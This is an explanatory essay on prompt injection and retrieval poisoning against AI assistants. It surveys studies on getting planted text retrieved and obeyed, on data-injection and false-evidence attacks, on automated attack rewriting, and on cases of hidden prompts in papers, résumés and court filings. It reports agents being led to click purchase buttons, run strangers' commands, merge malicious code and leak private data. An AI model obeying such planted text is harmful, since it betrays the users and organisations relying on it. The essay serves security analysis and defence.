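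An outsider knows least about the competing documents. An attacker who can't see the index can't calculate $s_K(\mathbf{q})$, so can't tell whether a planted text will succeed. Knowing this threshold would not make the problem easy. Chang and colleagues prove that for simplified embedding models, deciding whether any short run of tokens can beat a given score is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Their attacker therefore raises the score as far as the budget allows, with no guarantee that it will be enough.

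The same condition suggests that planted text is most likely to succeed on topics the company has written little about. If the finance department has published several clear pages on travel claims, the fifth-best score will be high. But an attacker's note about a new expenses system may face almost no competition if the company has never written about that system.

### What makes retrieval harder

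Chang and colleagues tested systems that search only by vector similarity. They acknowledge that two common additions, keyword search and rerankers, might weaken the attack, but did not test either.

Keyword search usually uses BM25, a formula that scores a piece of text by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Many systems combine keyword search with vector search, which is called hybrid search. Hybrid search should hinder an attacker who chooses tokens only for their effect on the vector, because those tokens may not appear in the question.

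Thornton tested this with 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack used two planted documents, one that looked harmless and one that contained the harmful instructions, and counted as retrieved only if both ranked in the top five results. Vector search retrieved both documents in 38% of the 50 attacks, and hybrid search did so in none.

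The result changed when Thornton tuned the documents for both kinds of search. All 25 attacks got both documents into the results, although the index in this test held only 2,000 posts, so fewer posts competed with them. The tuned documents also appeared for unrelated questions. Only 20–44% of the attacks, depending on the weight given to keywords, kept the rate of this below the 30% limit that Thornton set for a hidden attack. That matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed for months, but less to one who needs only one employee to open the false form. On a set of Wikipedia articles, hybrid search made no difference, and both documents reached the results every time.

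Sung and colleagues found similar results. When the planted documents contained the whole question, hybrid search put at least one in the top ten for 100% of the scientific questions and 91% of the medical ones. Hybrid search seems good at stopping text tuned only for vector similarity, but it does little against text that repeats the user's likely words, which is also the easiest kind to write.

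A reranker is a second model that compares each of the top results from the first search with the question in more detail and keeps only a few. It tends to favour passages that directly answer the question. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that many earlier attacks do much worse once a system splits documents into pieces and reranks them, because the attackers tuned each document as a whole.

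To measure the effect of splitting, Nie and colleagues compared how similar a whole planted document and its best piece were to the question. With the smallest pieces they tried, documents from three earlier attacks typically kept only about a third of their similarity. They estimate that a piece needs to keep about 70% to get past a reranker reliably, and none of those documents reached that level. They then wrote documents in which each piece made sense and answered the question by itself. These kept about 81%, and only 7% of them fell below the estimated limit. Splitting is therefore a problem mainly for an attacker who spreads the message over a long document, since an email short enough to fit in one piece isn't split.

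Some defences look for signs of tampering in the text itself, for example by measuring perplexity, which is how unpredictable a passage is to a language model. In the full version of *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, ordinary documents had an average perplexity of 46.6 and planted ones 154.1, so a filter could separate them easily. When the researchers repeated the planted text within the same document, its perplexity fell to 14.4, well below that of ordinary documents. They concluded that such filters fail against an attacker who adapts. A filter that also rejected unusually predictable text might catch the repetition, but they did not test one. Qian's planted documents were written to be fluent from the start, and their average perplexity was 32.4, against 28.4 for ordinary documents.

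Chang and colleagues also tried blanking out random words in a document, hoping to remove the attacker's. Blanking ten words made almost no difference. Removing exactly the right tokens did weaken the attack, but a defender has no reliable way to identify them, and the most common one in the finance collection was the ordinary word "business".

Other filters look for pieces that match the question suspiciously well. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing retrieved pieces that are unusually dense with words from the question and its likely answer. But a good answer may also use those words. Sung and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which rejects any piece containing more than a set share of the question's words. They measured how much it lowered ranking quality, scored from 0 to 1,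 when there was no attack.

A lenient version of the rule removed every planted document that repeated the full question. It lowered ranking quality for ordinary searches only slightly on the scientific collection, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved it on the medical collection, from 0.267 to 0.134. For 78% of the scientific questions, it also let through planted documents that used only four of the question's words. A strict version reduced that to 5.3%, but ranking quality on the scientific collection fell to 0.082. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem in the research they surveyed, where many defences assume that planted text looks abnormal, while recent attacks use fluent text that fits the collection.

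A source filter avoids this by ignoring the wording and limiting which sources the system may search for a given question. If the assistant answers expenses questions only from the finance department's own pages, neither of the attacker's emails gets a score. However, the filter also excludes finance's helpful email reply, which came fourth in the example. It fails if the attacker's text is already on a trusted page, for instance because a colleague copied it there in good faith. Chang, Sung, Thornton and their co-authors did not test such filters, so their experiments don't measure how much protection one would give.

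### Tests that start after retrieval

Many earlier studies of indirect prompt injection skipped the retrieval step. According to Chang and colleagues, researchers usually put the planted instructions in the latest email and have the user ask about that email, build a collection that contains only the planted text, or require the user's question to include special trigger words. In each case the planted text is certain to enter the context, so the success rate measures only how well the text influences the model once it is there.

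That is a reasonable test when the real situation works the same way, as with résumé screening or a request to summarise a particular web page. But it can't measure how often an attack would succeed when planted text has to compete with the other messages in a large mailbox for one of five retrieval slots.

Chang and colleagues tested the whole sequence on the Enron corpus, a large collection of real emails from the failed energy company. They chose a user with at least 50 sent and 50 received messages and had a language model write ten questions the user might ask, such as how to handle deals that a broker had reported but the company had not recorded. They planted one email for each question. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and could search mail, look up contacts and send messages. Some versions of the assistant could also run programs.

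The assistant often reworded the question before searching, which made repeating the user's question in the planted email less effective. That method got the email into the top five results for only 56% of searches in one task. Emails with the ten optimised tokens reached the top five every time in the GPT-4o tests. The most successful version combined the optimised tokens with the user's question. The table compares this version with the same instructions placed directly in the context.

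| What the planted email tried to make GPT-4o do | Order placed in the context by the researchers | Email that the assistant had to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed false answer | 4% | 16% |
| Add a phishing link to an email it was writing | 77% | 84% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 100% | 98% |
| Run a program that copies private keys, with one agent | 2% | 2% |
| Run the same program, with several cooperating agents | 58% | 80% |

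The private keys were SSH keys, files that let their owner log in to other computers. The paper's summary emphasises the 80% in the last row, which applies only to a system in which one agent searched the mail and another ran programs. With a single agent the same attack almost always failed, even though the planted email was in the context every time. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the program saw only a request from the other agent, which it trusted, and never the planted email.

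These rates come from ten questions with five runs each, and some varied widely between runs. The 58% had a standard deviation of 18 points, so the gap between it and 80% is less certain than it looks. Even so, the comparison shows a second problem with tests that start after retrieval. The words added to get an email retrieved can also change how the model responds to it. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, a single agent ran the program 4% of the time when the order was placed directly in its context, and 18–26% of the time with the versions it had to retrieve. A tester who multiplied one text's retrieval rate by another's influence rate could therefore get the wrong overall success rate.

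The embedding model does the ranking, so replacing GPT-4o with a newer model would change the score that planted text must beat only where the newer model words its searches differently. The rates in the table also depend on how readily GPT-4o follows instructions it finds in an email, and developers have since trained their models to resist such instructions.

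## Getting the model to obey or believe planted text

Training models to resist planted instructions has worked well, but it protects them much less against other kinds of planted text. Choi and colleagues tested an agent they built on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, in simulated workplaces. Of 935 attacks that used planted instructions, 0.2% succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks that passed off the attacker's text as trusted data.

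### Three forms of influence

Planted text can influence an answer in three ways, so the attacker in the expenses example could write three different emails. With an instruction, the attacker would tell the assistant to give out the address of the false form. With a data injection, the attacker would make part of the email's body look like a separate message from the finance department. With false evidence, the attacker would state that expense claims have moved to a new address.

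Choi and colleagues describe the difference between instructions and data injection with two formulas. Let $M$ be the model's output and $I$ the legitimate instructions from the developer and user. $D_T$ is trusted data that the tools generate themselves, such as the sender's address on an email. $D_U$ is untrusted data, such as the email's body, and $D_A$ is the text that the attacker adds to it. A planted instruction succeeds when

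$$M(I,\; D_T,\; D_U \Vert D_A) \approx M(I \Vert D_A,\; D_T,\; D_U)$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means that one text is embedded in another. The model responds almost as if the attacker's words had been part of its instructions, and it may abandon the user's task. A data injection succeeds when

$$M(I,\; D_T,\; D_U \Vert D_A) \approx M(I,\; D_T \Vert D_A,\; D_U)$$

Here the agent carries on with the user's task but relies on a sender's name or a tool result that the attacker made up.

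False evidence can work without either mistake, because the model can correctly treat the email as outside content and still repeat its false claims. Choi and colleagues make the same distinction when they exclude hidden résumé keywords from their definition of data injection, since the screening software reads those keywords as ordinary text from the applicant.

Resistance to one form of planted text need not carry over to another. A model that has learned to refuse orders from an email has learned which sources it may take orders from, but not how to check whether a sender's name is genuine or a stranger's statement is true. Ignoring outside text would often be the wrong response to false evidence, because an assistant may have no other way to learn facts such as where a company's expenses form is.

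### Text that imitates trusted data

Software usually gives an agent its tool results in a structured format such as JSON, which uses punctuation to separate one email from the next and the sender's name from the body. If someone types the same punctuation in an email, the mail tool marks it as plain text, and a conventional program follows exact rules to read it that way. A language model instead infers the structure from the whole text, so an email body that resembles the end of one email and the start of another can make the model read one email as two.

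Choi and colleagues first tested this without an agent, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 157 test cases with emails, calendars, code comments and web pages, and asked the models simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3–43.3% of attacks on JSON and 33.3–100% of attacks on web page data.

The imitation did not have to be exact. With GPT-5.2, versions with punctuation that a conventional program would have rejected still worked 35.8–43.3% of the time on JSON. When the attacker's fields did not form a complete and consistent fake record, the success rate across the six models fell to 11.8–20.0%.

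On a shopping site, researchers wrote a review that imitated a button for reading more reviews, and labeled the fake button with the internal number of the real purchase button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent clicked the purchase button. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, but not on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

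They also attacked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one attack, a stranger's comment on a software project contained a fake second comment under a maintainer's name. The user had asked the agent to apply only the maintainer's fix, but the agent ran the stranger's command. In another, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of the agent inspecting the code and finding it harmless. The agent then merged the malicious code without looking at it.

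Defences against planted instructions caught few data injections in the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. A filter on incoming text recognised 326 of the 935 instruction attacks but none of the 108 data injections. Another defence used a model to check whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. It allowed 94 of the data injections, which is unsurprising because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It flagged the other 14, but gave the right reason for only one.

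Two other defences worked better. Adding random characters to the names of data fields reduced the success rate of data injection from 49.1% to 28.7%, and the agent completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. The strictest system, which tracked where each piece of data came from and restricted its use, stopped every attack but reduced task completion to 36.5%.

The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably exaggerates how much harder it is to attack a model with instructions than with false data. The 935 instruction attacks already existed in a public benchmark, so developers had time to train against attacks like them. But the researchers designed the data injections themselves and knew the format of the agent's data. Data injection is also more limited. A forged sender's name, for example, helps an attacker only if the user's task depends on who sent the message.

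### False evidence with one planted text

In early research on false evidence, first posted in 2024, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question in collections of up to several million documents, and the systems gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The rate was 97% on Natural Questions, which had 2,681,468 genuine texts. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2.

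Each planted text had to meet two conditions. For selection, the system had to retrieve it. For influence, it had to make the model give the false answer when it was the only text in the context. But if the system retrieves five texts, five planted ones can displace every genuine one, so a high success rate may show only that the model had no genuine text in its context.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by allowing the attacker only one planted text per question. Under that limit, the earlier method succeeded 48–83% of the time, depending on the model, the question set and the attacker's access to the retrieval model. The paper's own method, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84–98% of the time on three question sets with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

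A CorruptRAG text repeats the question, which helps the system retrieve it, then says that older sources give an outdated answer and that recent data supports a different one. This gives the model a reason to discount the genuine texts beside it. There may also be few genuine texts that point to the correct answer. In a sample of 50 questions from Natural Questions, most had fewer than three among the top five retrieved texts.

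Zhang and colleagues compared this with planting text that orders the model to give the false answer. A detector built on a language model caught 95% of the planted orders and reduced their success rate to 6%. It caught only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, which still succeeded 92–94% of the time. The detector also wrongly flagged 20% of the genuine texts. Giving the model more correct information cut the earlier method's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded at least 80% of the time.

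The planted text in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) does more than claim that the answer has been updated. It acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. With one such text per question, the attack succeeded 86–91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO.

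The 61–63% rate on MS MARCO is easier to interpret than the higher rates. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115–127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, one for each test question. On average, 47% of the retrieved passages were planted, although at most one in five was written for the question being asked. The MS MARCO index held 9,139 genuine passages, and any planted text reached the top five for only 66% of questions. If planted text caused every success, it changed the answer in at least 92% of the cases where the system retrieved it. The overall rate was therefore lower mostly because the system retrieved no planted text for about a third of the questions.

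Lu and colleagues also found that a higher rank did not mean more influence. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, the 2024 method put a planted text in first place for 90% of questions and succeeded on 32%. ToxicRAG did so for 47% of questions and succeeded on 88%.

Their four models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and the results came from single runs. CorruptRAG succeeded only 28–77% of the time in their tests, well below the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on larger OpenAI models. None of these studies tested a current frontier model, so they don't show how often one would accept a single false text.

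The test questions were also about public facts, such as who played a character in a film. A model may have learned the answer in training, which gives it some basis for doubting the planted text. It has not learned the address of an employer's expenses form, so a false address may be easier to plant than a false fact about a film.

### Current resistance to planted instructions

Developers now publish test results on attacks that use planted instructions when they release a model. Many use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which collects attacks from public competitions to hijack AI agents. Its scenarios cover coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

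Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The 15-attempt rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports a 15-attempt rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

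The rates behind these averages differ widely by type of work. For Fable 5.1, the 15-attempt rate was 0.0% for tool use and 0.3% for coding, but 4.1% when the agent controlled a screen. VentureBeat described an even wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a screen without extra safeguards.

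The way a test treats safeguards also affects the result. Anthropic turned off its protections specific to prompt injection but kept the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Those classifiers redirected 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in one of the older model's 1,653 runs and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself, so the redirection doesn't explain the low success rate.

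OpenAI also runs its own tests with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models, so the result partly measures how well the model learned to resist one kind of attacker.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. The same is true of a stored note that gets many chances to work.

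Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful example because its published results cover up to 100 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one strong attack from Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed $1-(1-0.047)^{10}$, or about 38%, of the time. The measured rate for ten attempts was 33.6%. The table applies the same calculation to other results.

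| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Rate if independent | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p_i$ in scenario $i$, the benchmark averages $1-(1-p_i)^n$ over all the scenarios. For more than one attempt, that average is lower than the figure calculated from the average $p$, unless every scenario is equally vulnerable. For example, if half the scenarios are immune and an attempt succeeds 9.4% of the time in the rest, the average for one attempt is 4.7%, but the overall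 rate cannot exceed 50% no matter how many attempts the attacker makes.

The gap suggests that repeating the same kinds of attack mostly succeeds in scenarios that were already weak. Against Opus 4.5, an attacker still had a 37% chance of ending 100 attempts without a success. The remaining scenarios may still be vulnerable, because the attempts came from a fixed list, while someone attacking a particular assistant can study a failure and write something different.

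Gray Swan fills its list with attacks that work across many models, but they work best on the models that competitors were trying to break. Anthropic therefore publishes results only for models that the competitors did not target, to make the comparison between developers fairer. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 thus measures its resistance to attacks written for other models, and an attacker who designs text specifically for Fable 5.1 could succeed more often.

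Attackers can also repeat an attack by sending the same email to many people. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email that 1,000 assistants read would succeed once on average. But if the assistants all run the same model with similar settings, their outcomes are strongly correlated, and the email might work on nearly all of them or on none.

### What the attacker knows about the model and the task

Attackers can improve planted text if they can query the model, guess the user's task or see what the agent did. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested automated attacks on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo to measure the first two advantages.

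One method, GCG, uses the model's internal parameters to find tokens that make the model more likely to obey the planted instruction. With the other, TAP, the attacker only needs to be able to send text to the model and see the response. A second model writes several versions of the instruction, a third scores how well each one worked, and the best versions go into the next round.

Access to the parameters was the smaller advantage. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time and GCG about 24%. Replacing GCG's calculated choices with random ones worked about as well, which suggests that the parameters gave it little useful guidance. GCG attacks tuned on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 1% of the time against GPT-5. An outsider therefore can't rely on tuning attacks on a small open model, and needs to query the target model or something close to it.

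With such access, TAP succeeded against GPT-5 4.5% of the time when it knew the user's exact task. A general version, which the researchers developed on 18 sample combinations, succeeded 4.7% of the time, although some of the sample tasks were also in the test. Over four separate attempts, the general version succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations, compared with about 14% for the version that knew the task, which was more reliable on the combinations where it worked.

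The general version still required the attacker to know something about the setting. It was prepared on workplace, banking and chat tasks, and it never succeeded against GPT-5 on travel tasks. An attacker who knows that an assistant handles email and files may be able to write a general attack, but the same text might not work against an assistant that handles travel.

The text that worked also varied by model. Messages that claimed to be urgent orders from an administrator often succeeded against Qwen3-4B on the first try. GPT-5 usually ignored them, and the successful attacks on it presented the attacker's goal as part of the user's task.

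*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who doesn't know the user's request or the system prompt but can see what the agent does. After each attempt, a program records whether the agent completed the attacker's goal, completed part of it, detected the attack or ignored it. Another model uses this history to rewrite the planted text.

On 510 attack cases from AgentDojo, rewriting the attacks raised their success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 32.9% to 47.8%. The difference was larger on InjectAgent, another benchmark, where rewriting raised the success rates against four models from 0–3.6% to 33–90%. A tester who used only the standard attacks would have concluded that all four models were nearly immune.

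Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Code running the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 instead of a Claude model. The rewritten text achieved five of nine goals, while the original instructions achieved one. The rewritten text succeeded at leaking information and contacting outside servers, but never fully succeeded at changing files. The researchers had set the agent to approve its own actions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a person would have stopped it.

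Attacks on Qwen3.5-27B worked best when they combined feedback with a good starting point. Plain instructions never achieved the goals that involved direct harm, such as an unauthorised action. Rewriting the instructions after each failure achieved 18.3% of these goals, disguising them with text adapted from earlier competitions achieved 24.2%, and doing both achieved 66.7%.

To find out why rewriting works, Chen and colleagues examined 90 attacks inside Qwen3.5-27B. A model processes its context in layers, and in each one it gives some tokens more weight than others, which researchers call attention. Successful planted text received more attention in layers 31 to 47 than failed text did. Blocking attention to the planted text in those layers reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 when the researchers blocked it in earlier layers and 3 in later ones. Greatly increasing attention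 to the planted text changed the outcome in 15 of 32 failed attacks.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as a threshold above which the model switches from refusing to complying. If so, changing a few words could be enough to make a failed attack succeed. The evidence comes from a single model. About two-thirds of the successful attacks still worked after the blocking, so attention in those layers explains only part of the effect.

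An outsider who emails a company usually gets no feedback of this kind. A forwarded message arriving in the attacker's mailbox would confirm success, but silence could mean that the software never retrieved the email, that the model ignored it, or that nobody asked a relevant question. An attacker targeting a commercial assistant can practise on their own copy. Choi and colleagues recovered the data formats of several products by running and inspecting them. A private copy would not contain the company's documents, so it would help the attacker more with influencing the model than with getting the text selected.

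### The chance of the whole attack

Even if planted text changes the assistant's answer, the attacker may not get what they want. The employee might notice the strange address, or a user might refuse to approve an action. This adds a fourth factor, completion, to the product of write access, selection and influence.

Suppose the attacker can certainly send an email to the company, all three versions of the email mention travel claims, and the software retrieves each for 40% of expenses questions. Suppose also that 30% of employees who receive the false address enter their bank details. The influence rates below are illustrative and roughly in line with the studies above, which used different models and tasks.

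| Form of planted text | Selection | Influence | Completion | Overall chance | Expected successes in 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 40% | 1% | 30% | 0.12% | 0.2 |
| Data injection | 40% | 40% | 30% | 4.8% | 9.6 |
| False evidence | 40% | 80% | 30% | 9.6% | 19.2 |

The 80% figure for false evidence is the least certain because it comes from older and smaller models. If a current model accepted the false address only 10% of the time, the overall chance would be 1.2%, or about two successes in 200 questions, which is still ten times the rate for the instruction.

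Completion depends on the attacker's goal. If an instruction makes the assistant send private files by itself, no employee has to be fooled afterwards, and completion could be close to 100%. Asking the user to approve each action should lower it, but only if the user can tell what they are approving. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without showing which button it meant. The coding agents did show their reasons, but based them on the forged comment or the fake code review, so a user who read them carefully would have seen good reason to approve.

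## The narrow goals of these attacks

In the expenses example, the attacker wants the assistant to give one wrong address in its replies to one kind of question. The attacker also wants it to keep summarising mail and booking meetings as before, because an employee who has seen it make other mistakes is less likely to trust the form. This is a narrow goal, meaning a chosen effect on a chosen kind of request with all other behaviour unchanged.

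Let $T$ be the set of requests the attacker cares about, $f(q)$ the system's normal response to a request $q$, and $f'(q)$ its response once the attacker has planted the text. Let $G$ be the set of responses that would satisfy the attacker, such as any reply containing the false address. The goal is narrow if $T$ is a small share of all requests and the attacker wants

$$f'(q) \in G \ \text{ for } q \in T, \qquad f'(q) \approx f(q) \ \text{ for } q \notin T$$

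An attacker who takes over a system controls its response to every request, which normally requires control of the software or the system prompt. An attacker can also degrade a system, for instance by filling its index with junk, but this makes its answers worse in general, and users soon complain.

Some security tests already define success this narrowly. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, count an attack as successful if the model reveals one protected string, prints one override word or selects one forbidden action. They also run each task a second time with harmless text in place of the attacker's:

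$$\text{advantage} = \text{rate with the attacker's text} - \text{rate with harmless text}$$

The subtraction matters because a model sometimes does what the attacker wants without any help.

### Kinds of narrow goal

An attacker may want just one false answer. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that in March 2023 the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information.

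A favourable recommendation can be true. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the provider wanted users to choose its product, which always met the users' basic requirements. The 31 companies in Microsoft's report wanted assistants to remember them as trusted sources.

Other attackers want the system to do one thing. EchoLeak could make Copilot send out private data, and the fake review button that Choi and colleagues put on a shopping site made an agent click "purchase".

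An attacker may also want the system to refuse a request. Search Engine Journal reports that in the University of Turin experiments, hidden text made ChatGPT and Gemini decline to review a paper more than 98% of the time. Such an attack is easy to miss because chatbots also decline requests for ordinary reasons.

The best-documented goal is a favourable decision about the attacker's own document. Researchers, job applicants and people in court have all tried for one.

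### Papers written for an AI reviewer

After Nikkei Asia's report in July 2025, Lin searched a preprint server popular with computer scientists for phrases typical of hidden instructions and found 18 manuscripts that contained them, in white or microscopic type. In ten, the instructions were to give a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three supplied a full review outline, with strengths to praise and a few minor, easily fixed weaknesses to mention. This version is the hardest for an editor to spot because a review with no criticism looks odd.

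The same searches on four other preprint servers found nothing. Lin treats 18 as a minimum, because authors can delete the hidden text after review and most submission systems are closed to the public. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

Such instructions may work less reliably than the 98% success rate for positive reviews in the Turin experiments suggests. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden prompt that authors had actually used. The model still included negatives, despite the instruction to leave them out. Its review was very positive, but so was its review of the same paper without the hidden text, so the prompt gave almost no advantage. Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked the chatbot for criticism.

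A test without a control can therefore overstate the effect. If a chatbot praises 90% of papers without hidden text and 98% of papers with it, the hidden text has raised the rate of praise by 8 percentage points. Forced refusals are better evidence, since a chatbot rarely refuses to review a paper unprompted. Injected text has also raised review scores, from 5.34 to 7.99 in *Are We There Yet?* (2024), which Lin cites.

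*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable to manipulation while others resist it considerably better. It also describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI-review scores by 0.45 points on average, so an author can get some of the benefit of an attack without hiding anything.

### Résumés

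*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* covers 196,682 résumés from two collections. Hidden text appeared in 1.19% of the résumés in the collection from July 2024 to November 2025 and in 0.91% of those in the collection that went back to 2019.

The share of résumés with hidden text peaked in 2024, although the study's summary says the practice has increased noticeably. In the longer collection, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The number of such résumés probably still grew, because the number of applications did. The researchers suspect that applicants became more careful as employers learned to look for hidden text.

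The early years also affect what the 1% means. In 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, applicants were hiding lists of skills to get past keyword matching. Most of the hidden text is still of this kind, including lists of tools, invented experience, and requirements copied from the job advertisement. The study calls it data injection, using the term more broadly than Choi and colleagues do. Hidden text that makes untrue claims is false evidence.

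Applicants may prefer hidden keywords to hidden instructions because many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills, experience and education, then compare these with the job's requirements. An instruction to hire the applicant fits none of the fields and may be lost during sorting, whereas a hidden skill goes into the comparison.

Keywords also get past filters designed to catch commands. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text, two general-purpose detectors found 5% and 7% of those 100. A third found 87%, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged had hidden text. The researchers did better by looking for signs of concealment, such as type smaller than 4 points or nearly the same colour as the page, and then asking a model whether the text looked intentional.

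The study had no data on who got the jobs. *ResumeShield* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them cheated. The benefit collapsed when many cheated, as one would expect, since one applicant can rise in a ranking only if another falls.

### Court filings

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, punished two lawyers for prompt injection. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin calls the decision the country's first public precedent for such a punishment. The lawyers represented a machine operator who was suing a farm for overtime and other payments. Their petition contained white text on a white background that told any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, regardless of any other instructions.

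Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the wording fits an AI tool used by the employer's lawyers better than one used by the judge. The judge, Luis Carlos de Araujo Santos Júnior, concluded that the claimant's lawyers meant to influence either tool. Galileu, an AI tool that Brazil's labour courts use to analyse filings and draft documents, flagged the text and blocked it. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA*, the judge fined the lawyers R$84,200, which is 10% of the value of the claim and half the legal maximum. Their client still won part of the case.

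The state bar association suspended both lawyers for 30 days. According to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*, they denied trying to manipulate the judge and said they had wanted to protect their client from the AI. One said in a separate statement that she had not had access to the case file before the judgment.

Matthew Elliott's hidden text in Connecticut court filings was also meant for whichever AI tool might read it. He told the tool to agree and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake to correct in his favour. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the court found the text after someone there noticed that two of his filings had more white space than usual.

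The judge, Walter Spader Jr., ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more text, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon video on the morning of the hearing. He said the original instructions were meant to audit whether the court used AI.

*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August. Spader did not believe the audit explanation, and compared the hidden text to a private message to a decision-maker that the other side cannot see or answer. Elliott could have addressed any AI reader in visible text, so Spader took the hidden instruction as evidence of malicious purpose. Connecticut's rules on AI dealt with unreliable output and did not mention manipulated input, so Spader relied on the court's inherent authority and cited the Brazilian ruling.

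404 Media later gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about the hidden text, said it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was one trial of a crude instruction, so it is weak evidence about how well more sophisticated instructions would work.

More cases have followed in Brazil. In September 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reported the Supreme Court's first case, in which the lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed anguish. Such cases are rare among court filings, though. The Superior Court of Justice scanned nearly six million documents with software that flagged 116, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, according to Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. That is about one in 150,000 documents scanned.

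Most of the résumés in the 1% figure contained keywords rather than explicit commands, so the figure is not a fair comparison. Counting only explicit commands leaves roughly 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, which is still about 100 times the rate in the Brazilian court. One possible reason is that lawyers risk their licences, while a job applicant risks only one application. The court's software may also have missed some documents, since people checked only those it flagged.

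### Why a small target helps the attacker

Narrow attacks need little text. At the lower price that Chang and colleagues reported, about $0.21 for each question's planted document, attacking ten questions would cost $2.10. Corrupting the answers to 100,000 questions would cost $21,000 and require 100,000 documents, and somebody would probably notice that many.

They also need little inside knowledge. The résumé study assumes that applicants know employers use automated screening but can't see the system's design, its prompts or how it reads files. None of the hidden text it found showed signs of the automated tuning that academic attacks use. Elliott didn't even know whether the court used AI to review filings, and it did not.

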